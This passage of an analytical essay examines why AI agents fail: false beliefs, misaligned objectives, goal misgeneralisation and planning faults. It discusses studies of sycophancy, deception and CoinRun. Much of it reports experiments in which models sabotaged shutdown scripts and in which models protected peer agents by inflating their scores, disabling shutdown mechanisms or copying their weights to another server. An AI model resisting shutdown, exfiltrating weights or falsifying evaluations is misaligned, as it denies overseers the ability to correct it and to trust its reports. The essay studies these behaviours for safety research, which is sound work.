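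In the sycophancy experiment, the models were not told what to believe about approval. Xu and colleagues assume that training had already taught them to confuse satisfying a user with agreeing. If so, the confusion was easy to overcome, because the models readily corrected users once a short history showed that corrections won approval.

### Whether such failures are rational

These failures can be both rational given the agent's beliefs and errors given its evidence. If an agent deceives because it believes the risk of detection is 0.1, deceiving is the best choice given that belief. But if it has been caught in half of its past attempts, its estimate of the risk is an error given that evidence.

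The theory avoids this objection by treating the agent's hypotheses as fixed. In Esponda and Pouzo's framework, the agent never considers that its model might be wrong, though they point out that real agents often know their models are approximations. A sensible agent that predicted one detection in ten and saw five would begin to doubt its assumptions. An agent that can't do this has a defect, even if all its choices follow from its beliefs.

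Persistent deception is also weak evidence that an agent considers only low detection rates. Such an agent deceives whatever the true detection rate is, but so does an agent that doesn't mind being detected. In the example above, raising the loss from 4 to 10 would distinguish them, because only the first agent would stop deceiving.

The distinction affects the remedy. Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that cannot form the beliefs that would justify deception, for example by setting a minimum for the agent's risk estimate. A minimum of 0.3 would keep the agent in the example honest. But if the gain from undetected deception rose from 1 to 10, the agent would expect deception to be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8, and would deceive. It still wants what deception would get it, and refrains only when it overestimates the risk by enough. No minimum would deter an agent that doesn't mind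 being detected.

### False beliefs about approval and the desire for approval

Xu and colleagues present sycophancy as the result of a false belief, but the assistant in their theory also has a misaligned objective, because it cares about approval and not about whether its answers are true. That objective alone explains much of its sycophancy. When agreement wins approval more often than correction does, even an assistant that knows both rates will agree. Xu and colleagues motivate their theory by saying that the people who rate answers often favour agreement, which would make an assistant that seeks approval sycophantic even without a false belief.

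The false belief makes a difference only where correcting users wins more approval and the assistant fails to find this out. If we weight every combination of approval rates equally, correction wins more approval in half of them. In half of those, the assistant corrects users despite its misspecified model, which leaves a quarter of all combinations where the false belief can make a difference.

An assistant that wants to help might also agree with a user because it wrongly thinks that the user is right, or that a correction would do more harm than good. An experimenter could test whether an assistant wants to help or seeks approval by telling it, truthfully, that the user prefers agreement but will lose money by acting on the false claim. An assistant that seeks approval will agree, while one that wants to help and knows that the claim is false should correct the user. The experiment by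 Xu and colleagues cannot distinguish these motives because they prompted every model to seek the user's approval.

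## Different objectives and misunderstood instructions

An agent can be well informed and plan well, yet choose badly by its designers' standards because its objective differs from the one they intended, as with the assistant that seeks approval.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. In *goal misspecification*, a developer or user gives the system an imperfect proxy for the intended objective. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns the wrong general lesson from its training, which can happen even when the rewards were correct.

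### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

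This choice looks foolish if the agent's objective is to get the coin, but it is sensible if the objective is to get as far right as possible. An agent with either objective would have earned the same reward throughout training.

The number of coins collected is weak evidence of which objective the agent has, because the coin is often on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same failure, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The study suggests that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible and could be touched only by accident. Their agent missed it slightly less often, so the coin may have had some influence.

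### Whether the agent misjudged where the coin was

The agent may want the coin but believe that it is always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues introduce the failure by saying that an agent might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, which sounds more like a false belief than a different objective.

Their formal definition doesn't separate the two. It compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that it was following some unoptimised rule $d$:

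$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

$\eta$ gives the probability of each reward function or rule before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in a new environment but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues moved the goal and examined a path to the goal's old location. The path was about $e^{15.9}$, or 8 million, times more probable if the agent was pursuing a reward than if it was following a rule. But an agent that wanted to reach the goal and thought it hadn't moved would take the same path. The definition distinguishes competent from incompetent behaviour, whether the agent has the wrong objective or a false belief about where the goal is.

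Two of their other experiments are more relevant to the question. In the first, they showed 950 images from different stages of the game to the agent's *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This suggests that the critic did not value coins, but a critic that could not recognise a coin would give the same result.

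When the end wall was also made permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. An agent that wanted the coin and believed it was beside the wall should have stopped there to look for it. The agent might instead believe that the coin is always further to the right, but no observation could correct that belief. The belief would affect the agent's behaviour exactly as a desire to move right would, so we may as well call it the objective.

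A better test would first check that the network detects the coin, perhaps by training a simple classifier to predict the coin's presence from the network's internal signals. The experimenter could then put a coin within easy reach. Suppose an agent that wants coins gains 10 units of utility from getting the coin and loses 0.1 by making the detour. It should make the detour if its credence that the object is a coin exceeds 0.01. If the network clearly detects the coin and the agent still runs past, a mistake about the coin's location is a poor explanation for its behavior.

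*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and received negative reward. It could observe this reward, but may never have learned to use it as a sign that something was wrong.

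More varied training can prevent the failure in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These results don't show whether the original agent had a false belief or a different objective, because varied training could correct either.

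Rare variations may not be enough if training aims only at a high average reward. If the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right loses at most 1% of the available reward, and training may stop before correcting such a small loss. An alternative is to minimise the agent's worst *regret*, the gap between what it earns in a level and the most it could have earned there. Running past the coin then counts as a large failure, however rare such levels are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case expected regret. In its experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

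### Rewards that treat means as ends

In another game that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy, and the agent came to pursue keys as an end in themselves. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it even tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

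Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a reward function can itself confuse means with ends. Suppose an assistant learns what Alice likes from her choices, and she chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Common methods of learning rewards cannot distinguish these motives because they assume that people choose based only on what they get immediately, when people also consider what they expect to follow.

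Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how harmful this can be. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has no reward. Each attempt to leave has a small probability of taking the agent to an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1. From there, the agent can stay for any length of time or go on to the goal, which has a large reward. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

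Let the goal be worth 100 and let each attempt to leave the common state succeed with probability 0.01. One round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of $x$ instead of −1. Staying there earns $x$ per step, while the round trip earns $(100 + x)/102$. Staying is better when

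$$x > \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99,$$

so a reward of 1, a hundredth of what the goal is worth, makes the agent stay in the intermediate state forever. By the true reward it then loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

Even a slight confusion of means and ends can produce such an error. When later rewards are included, the intermediate state is worth about 97 more than the common state. If the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% this longer-term value, the intermediate state's learned reward is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, produces this error if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

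The proof covers only this example, but the paper describes a similar failure in a 2018 experiment. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward function. The agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key and complete the level, but completing the level ended the game and any further reward. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting a reward for being close to the key. It seemed stuck to a spectator, but better information about how to reach the key would not have changed its behavior.

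An agent could put off shutting down for the same reason. If people want it to shut down and the learned reward function also rewards steps towards shutting down, the agent gets the most reward by staying on and repeating those steps. An observer might conclude that it wanted to survive.

### Misaligned objectives, knowing violations and mistakes

An agent can have a misaligned objective without knowing that anyone would object. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use "misalignment" more narrowly, to mean that an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If the system causes harm without realising it, they call this a mistake, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance.

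An agent is misaligned in this sense when it knowingly violates its developer's intent in a harmful way. The definition mentions only the developer, but an agent can also knowingly go against what its user wants.

The CoinRun agent has a misaligned objective but does not commit a knowing violation. It was trained only on images and rewards, and nothing suggests that it represents what its designers wanted. An agent can also commit a knowing violation while sharing its designers' objective, as the table shows.

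| Case | Is the objective misaligned? | Does the agent know that someone would object? |
|---|---|---|
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Yes | No |
| The power-grid agent overloads a line that it thinks is sound | No | No |
| The shop's agent exceeds its spending cap to earn the owner more profit | No | Yes |
| The shop's agent hides losses so that the owner will keep using it | Yes | Yes |

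Whether the agent in the spending cap case shares the owner's objective depends on why the owner set the cap. If he only wanted to protect his profit, the agent shares his objective but disagrees about the means. If he cares about the cap for its own sake, the agent's objective also differs from his.

Shah and colleagues do not clearly separate knowing from unknowing violations, because they use "know" very broadly in a definition they chose for brevity. They count as knowing both a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct and cases in which training has taught a model to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. An agent with such a bias may never recognise that anyone would object, so telling it could change its behaviour, whereas an agent that commits a knowing violation already has this information.

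### An agent that misunderstands its instructions

Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent to clear the old stock by Friday. He means for it to sell the stock at a discount, but the agent has it thrown away. The agent might want empty shelves, or it might want to do what the owner asked but have misunderstood him. In the second case, its objective is the intended one, and throwing the stock away was subjectively rational.

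A misunderstanding of this kind can become a misaligned objective. One agent might treat the owner's words as evidence of what he wants and keep revising its interpretation. Another might interpret the words once and adopt that interpretation as its goal. Both start throwing the stock away. If the owner later explains that he meant a sale, the first will stop because it still aims to do what he asked, while the second, whose goal is now empty shelves, will carry on.

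An agent may ask questions out of habit rather than to understand. Shah and colleagues (2022) describe giving the language model Gopher ten examples of algebra problems, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When they gave it problems with no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?". It had learned to ask at least one question before answering, whether or not it needed the information.

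### Models that resisted shutdown

Researchers have disagreed about whether some language models misunderstood their instructions when they resisted being shut down. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit group, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. A model could allow the shutdown, or disable the shutdown script and finish the problems.

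OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, but three OpenAI models sometimes did not. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, even without the instruction.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended Palisade's work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the message added that shutdown should go ahead even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell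 to 2% only when the message also said that this instruction took priority over all others.

Schlatter and colleagues found that the instruction's placement mattered as well as its wording. Models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because OpenAI, for one, trains its models to put developers' instructions first. In the worst case, a model interfered with the shutdown 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

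### Google DeepMind's explanation and Palisade's reply

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, since the user had asked them both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. The team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version of the instructions.

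| Instructions | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Put shutdown before all other instructions, and allow it by requesting the next problem | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

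The team counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, including an attempt to save the answers, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run.

In 89% of the runs in which Gemini had a shutdown instruction but did not comply at once, its chain of thought, the reasoning text it wrote before acting, included confused doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, but did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

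Thorstad likewise finds the experiments weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The experiments used a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive. Their explanation was something like a drive to complete tasks, and Google DeepMind's results were consistent with it. They also pointed out that telling models to put shutdown first had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. They argued that experimenters can find a prompt to eliminate almost any behaviour, so finding one does not explain why the behaviour occurred.

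### Why a successful clarification does not prove confusion

Suppose a model's only objective is to do what the user wants. The user has asked it to solve the problems and to allow shutdown, and it assigns a probability of 0.4 to the user wanting shutdown to take priority. If wrongly continuing would be as bad as wrongly stopping, it should keep working. If the user clearly says that shutdown takes priority, that probability rises close to 1, so the model allows the shutdown.

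Another model knows all along that the user wants shutdown to come first, but it also has a drive to finish its task. Finishing is worth 3 to it, obeying an ordinary instruction 2, and obeying an emphatic one 5, so it resists after the ordinary instruction and complies after the emphatic one. The clarification has the same effect on both models, although one had misunderstood the instruction and the other had knowingly violated it.

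The results for Grok 4 fit the competing-drive explanation somewhat better. Telling it to accept shutdown even with the task unfinished removed most of the ambiguity but lowered its resistance by only five percentage points. The statement that lowered it to 2% was both clearer and much more forceful, so that result doesn't show which explanation is right. Grok 4 may also have understood the words but suspected, as Gemini did, that the real task was to get around the shutdown.

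The team noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped issuing commands because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown, when it was supposed to request the next problem. The clarified instructions corrected this misunderstanding, so part of the improvement probably had nothing to do with priorities or drives.

The evidence for a drive to survive is weaker. In Palisade's experiments, resistance rose substantially when the prompt warned that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again. This could reflect a drive to survive, or the models may have taken the warning for fiction and played the expected part. In Google DeepMind's test, the threat of replacement made no difference once the instructions were clear, so any such drive in those models was too weak to override a clear order.

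An experimenter could separate confusion from a competing drive by varying the clarity and forcefulness of the instruction independently. A calm explanation of why the user wants shutdown to come first should increase a confused model's compliance as much as an emphatic order does. Capital letters and words like "must", without new information about priorities, should increase compliance more in a model that understands the user but has a competing drive than in a confused one.

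### Models that protected other models

The results of a 2026 study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz seem harder to explain by conflicting instructions. The researchers found that models would protect another AI agent from being shut down, which they called *peer preservation*. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that they tested seven models in scenarios at a fictional company. The model had to assess another agent or manage the files that stored it, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other agent's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to protect the agent, and the prompts did not stress the importance of completing the task.

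All seven models sometimes protected the other agent. Some inflated its scores, changed the setting that controlled its shutdown, or copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the other agent had been a good partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly and refused to do the task.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the design in more detail. Records of past work gave the other agent a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. In one scenario, a company's accounts showed steady losses, so the rules required the lowest grade for the agent responsible, which would trigger its shutdown. In another, the model was supposed to move only files updated in 2025 or later, but the agent's weights dated from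 2024. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro once copied the weights and changed the date to make them qualify. A model that didn't understand the rule would have had little reason to do this, so it looks like a knowing violation.

Other results have more innocent explanations. A model that reads that an agent has earned a trust score of 9.5 may reasonably suspect that the agent's failing test score is a fluke. It would then raise the test score for that reason, even if it had no wish to save the agent. Saving a copy of an important file before deleting it is ordinary caution. The published rates for copying weights and disabling the shutdown mechanism give only the share of runs in which the model did these things. To show that the model was protecting an agent, researchers would have to compare those rates with how often it saves an ordinary file that looks equally valuable.

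The models may also have recognised the scenario as fiction. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports this criticism, along with the suggestion that the models were imitating the protectiveness of the people whose writing they had learned from. The company in the scenarios was called OpenBrain, like the company in *AI 2027*, a widely read story about AI escaping human control. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and that the researchers had never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect each other.

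The replication tested five of the models and also found that, in most scenarios, they protected better partners more. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, so the exact rates for this model are unreliable.

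In a version of the replication where the other agent was replaced with a human employee who might lose their job, four models protected the person about as much as they had protected the agent. This counts against the idea that the models have a special loyalty to other AI systems. A reluctance to harm colleagues would explain this result better, and models might have acquired that reluctance from human writing or from training to avoid harm.

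Some evidence also suggests that the models knew they were disobeying. The replication used another language model to classify Kimi K2.5's chain of thought. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi protected the other agent, its reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. This makes it unlikely that Kimi simply failed to notice the conflict, but it doesn't establish Kimi's motive, since a chain of thought may not reflect what drives an action.

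More reasoning reduced the behaviour in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 but increased it in Gemini 3 Flash. The extra reasoning may have led Gemini to find reasons for protecting the other agent or to misinterpret the task. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the increase well, because more reasoning should reduce careless mistakes.

An experimenter could narrow down the motive by telling the model that the company keeps a complete backup of the other agent and will restore it next week. A model that wanted to prevent a permanent loss would then have no reason to copy the weights. If the model also knew the test results were accurate and still inflated the score, it would more likely be acting out of loyalty to its partner or playing a role.

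## Failures of planning and consistency

The shop agent that swapped its two probabilities already had the right credence and objective, but it made a mistake in using them to choose. Better information or a better objective would therefore not have helped.

Different planning faults need different remedies. If the agent declines a good order in one run out of ten for no reason, it makes random errors, and a majority vote over three runs is wrong less than 3% of the time. If it swaps the probabilities every time, it has a systematic bias, and a vote repeats the mistake because all the runs agree. An agent that is still comparing suppliers when the deadline arrives has too little time to compute, and a faster machine would improve its choice. An agent may also work out that it should order, write this down and then decline. More time won't help it, because its judgement was already right.

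These faults can overlap. For example, a shortcut that saves time may produce the same error in every run.

### When thinking has a cost

Stopping before finding the best option can be rational. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe several standards of rationality that allow for limited computing power. An agent with *calculative rationality* would eventually find the best act, though perhaps too late to use it. Under Herbert Simon's *bounded rationality*, an agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it.

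Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a more exact standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that its machine could run would do better in its environment:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E, U)$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that the machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the expected utility, under the objective $U$, of running program $\ell$ on $M$ in the environment $E$. The definition compares whole programs, so a bounded-optimal agent may make some choices that look poor individually. Russell and Subramanian showed that designers can build provably bounded-optimal programs for some simple machines. They also defined a weaker property that is easier to achieve, which requires a program running on a machine faster than $M$ by some fixed factor to do as well as the best program on $M$.

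Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied a similar idea to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). A person is *resource-rational* if they think in the way that best balances good results against the time and effort the thinking takes. This can explain some apparent biases, such as people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. They may start from that number and adjust it step by step, stopping when another step would improve accuracy too little to justify the time.

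### An example of stopping early

Suppose the shop's agent has to plan a delivery route. It has the map and all the addresses, but there are far too many routes to compare. Each route it works out saves between 0 and 100 compared with the current one, with every amount equally likely, and takes computing time worth 2. If the best route so far saves $s$, the next one beats it with probability $(100-s)/100$, and does so by $(100-s)/2$ on average. The expected gain from working out another route is therefore

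$$\frac{(100-s)^2}{200}.$$

The expected gain from another attempt is 12.5 when the best route so far saves 50, so the agent should continue. When the best route saves 80, the expected gain is only 2, which equals the cost of another attempt. The agent should therefore take the first route that saves at least 80. On average, it will need five attempts and find a route that saves 90, for a net gain of 80. If it always made twenty attempts, the best route would save about 95, but the attempts would cost 40, leaving a net gain of only 55.

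The agent would have lost money by looking for a route that saves 99, though an observer with a day to spare might find one and conclude that the agent plans badly. In effect, the agent has an aspiration level, as Simon proposed, and the cost of computing determines what that level should be.

Deciding when to stop also takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because it judges programs only by how well they perform. An agent can follow the rule "stop at 80" without deriving it.

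### Whether the cost of thinking can excuse any error

An investigator who can choose the cost per attempt freely can justify any stopping point. If the agent accepts the first route that saves at least 30, a cost of 70²/200 = 24.5 makes that choice optimal. If it accepts the first route it finds, however bad, a cost of 50 makes that choice optimal. Inferring a planner and a reward together raises a similar problem, since the investigator can adjust one unknown to explain whatever the other does not.

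The owner can test this explanation by measuring the cost independently, for example from the computing bill. If each attempt costs 2, an agent that stops at 30 gives up an expected gain of 24.5 to save 2. The owner can also make computing ten times cheaper. An agent that stopped at 30 because each attempt cost 24.5 would now face a cost of 2.45, and should hold out for a saving of about 78. If it still stops at 30, the cost of thinking does not explain its behaviour.

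An agent that passes this second test may still not serve its owner. Its developers may have penalised long computations so heavily in training that it treats each attempt as costing 24.5 when the shop pays only 2. It then plans well for a misaligned objective, one that puts more weight on saving effort than the owner does.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do as well as their abilities allow. They define *goal-directedness* as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

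$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0},$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is the best result that an agent with the model's abilities could expect. A weak model can score 1 if it does its best, and a strong model that makes little effort can score close to 0.

In one task, a model had three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%. To estimate $R_c$, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated heights equally well in the larger task. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's measuring ability would let it reach 17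 but it averages 16, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

Most of the eight models, all available by early 2025, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Even the best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, appeared to score slightly below 1 when they had to gather information, although the difference was within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and continued without taking them.

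Low ability does not explain the shortfall, because the score already accounts for ability. Everitt and colleagues also ruled out the larger task's longer text as the cause. The models nearly always understood that they had to measure the blocks before stacking them. But Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that skips measurements may therefore be following an objective it learned in training, and may be planning well by that objective.

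Raising the stakes could help separate these explanations. A model that weighs accuracy against effort should measure more when accuracy matters more, while one that fails to act on its own advice may not. Everitt and colleagues tried a rough version of this test on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed, so lack of effort may explain part of the shortfall but probably not all of it.

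### Correct calculations followed by the wrong action

Gemini's note about taking more measurements is a single anecdote. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how often a model fails to act on its own calculations. They gave Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized language models from Google, a set of buttons that paid random rewards, with a different average for each button. The model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could, so it had to divide them between the best button so far and buttons it knew less about.

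A standard method called UCB, short for upper confidence bound, gives each button the value

$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the number of the current press and $n$ is how often the agent has pressed that button. The second term is larger for buttons with few presses, and infinite for a button with none, so the agent tries every button before repeating any. The researchers told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write down the method, calculate the values and act on them.

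Its values picked out the right button 87% of the time. Yet even when they did, the model chose the right button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction and appendix give slightly different figures for some of these results.)

Schmied and colleagues call this a *knowing-doing gap*, but their sample response suggests that some of the errors occur before the model acts. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times, and had not tried the other buttons. It correctly gave the untried buttons infinite values and wrote that it would explore them later. It then concluded that green had the highest value and pressed green. Its action matched its stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted the values it had just given. The researchers counted reasoning as correct if the values identified the right button, whatever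 the model concluded from them. They had turned off random sampling for this response, so an unlucky draw cannot explain the error.

Another result suggests that the model's difficulty is mainly with untried buttons. When it was made to try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB. If it were generally unable to act on its calculations, it should have kept choosing poorly after those first tries.

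The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, had a clearer systematic bias. If one button appeared many times in its record of past presses, the model chose that button up to 96% of the time, even when the record showed a better one. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to imitate text. Reinforcement learning on the button task reduced the bias, and a bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons the model tried from 50% to 70%. The experiments covered only one model family, and much larger models may behave differently.

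### Consistent and variable errors

Researchers can separate random errors from systematic ones by running a model many times on the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this approach to ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They split the average error into two parts. The squared *bias* measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and the *variance* measures how much its answers vary around that average. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

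$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i (\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i)}$$

where the sums run over the tasks.

Suppose the shop's agent considers ten good orders many times each, and scores 1 for ordering and 0 for declining. If it places a given order with probability $p$, the error on that order is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The table gives the averages for three agents.

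| The agent's behaviour | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines each order in 20% of runs | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Always declines the same two orders | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines each order in 80% of runs | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

The first two agents make equally many mistakes, but only the first one's mistakes vary from run to run. Averaging four of the first agent's answers would cut the variance to 0.04 and leave the squared bias unchanged, so its error-incoherence would fall to 0.5, but averaging would not reduce the second agent's error.

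Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors varied more. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all except Sonnet 4.

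As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, which suggests that the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

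### What variable errors show about goals

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure is weak evidence about goals. A model can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability, without any tendency to pursue a bad outcome. The second agent in the table has an error-incoherence of zero whether it wants to avoid a particular supplier, wrongly believes that the supplier is a fraud, or misreads the supplier's price list in the same way every time.

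Variable errors do not rule out a stable objective either. Suppose an agent wants to divert 100 from the shop each month and takes it from one of ten accounts, chosen at random. If the owner checks the accounts separately, he finds money missing from any given account in 10% of months. The error is 0.1 and the variance is 0.09, so error-incoherence is 0.9. If he checks only the shop's total, exactly 100 is missing every month, and error-incoherence is zero. The agent's objective is the same in both cases, but the result depends on which outcome the owner scores. Varying one's actions can also be the best strategy against an opponent, as a commenter on the post noted.

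The researchers replied that their measure was better described as the consistency of errors across samples, and that they had overstated some of the implications. They revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also argued that a deceptive model would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, so its errors would show up as bias. But RobertM had already suggested that a deceptive model could seem friendly and have high error-incoherence during testing. This could happen if it behaved well in the tests and its few remaining errors were random.

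The finding about longer reasoning has a rival explanation too. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* points out that a long argument may justify more of the available answers than a short one. The questions themselves would then make longer attempts end in more varied answers, whatever model was answering. A commenter on RobertM's post objected instead that harder tasks cause more mistakes. But more frequent mistakes do not by themselves raise error-incoherence. In the table, the agent that errs in 80% of runs has lower error-incoherence than the one that errs in 20%.

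The tasks also limit what the experiments can show about misaligned objectives. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believed the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect bias to dominate if the training objective itself is wrong, as it was for the assistant that developers trained to seek approval. Their results are good evidence that the tested models often fail differently from one run to the next, but weak evidence about what a more capable model with a misaligned objective would do.

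### What consistency tests can show

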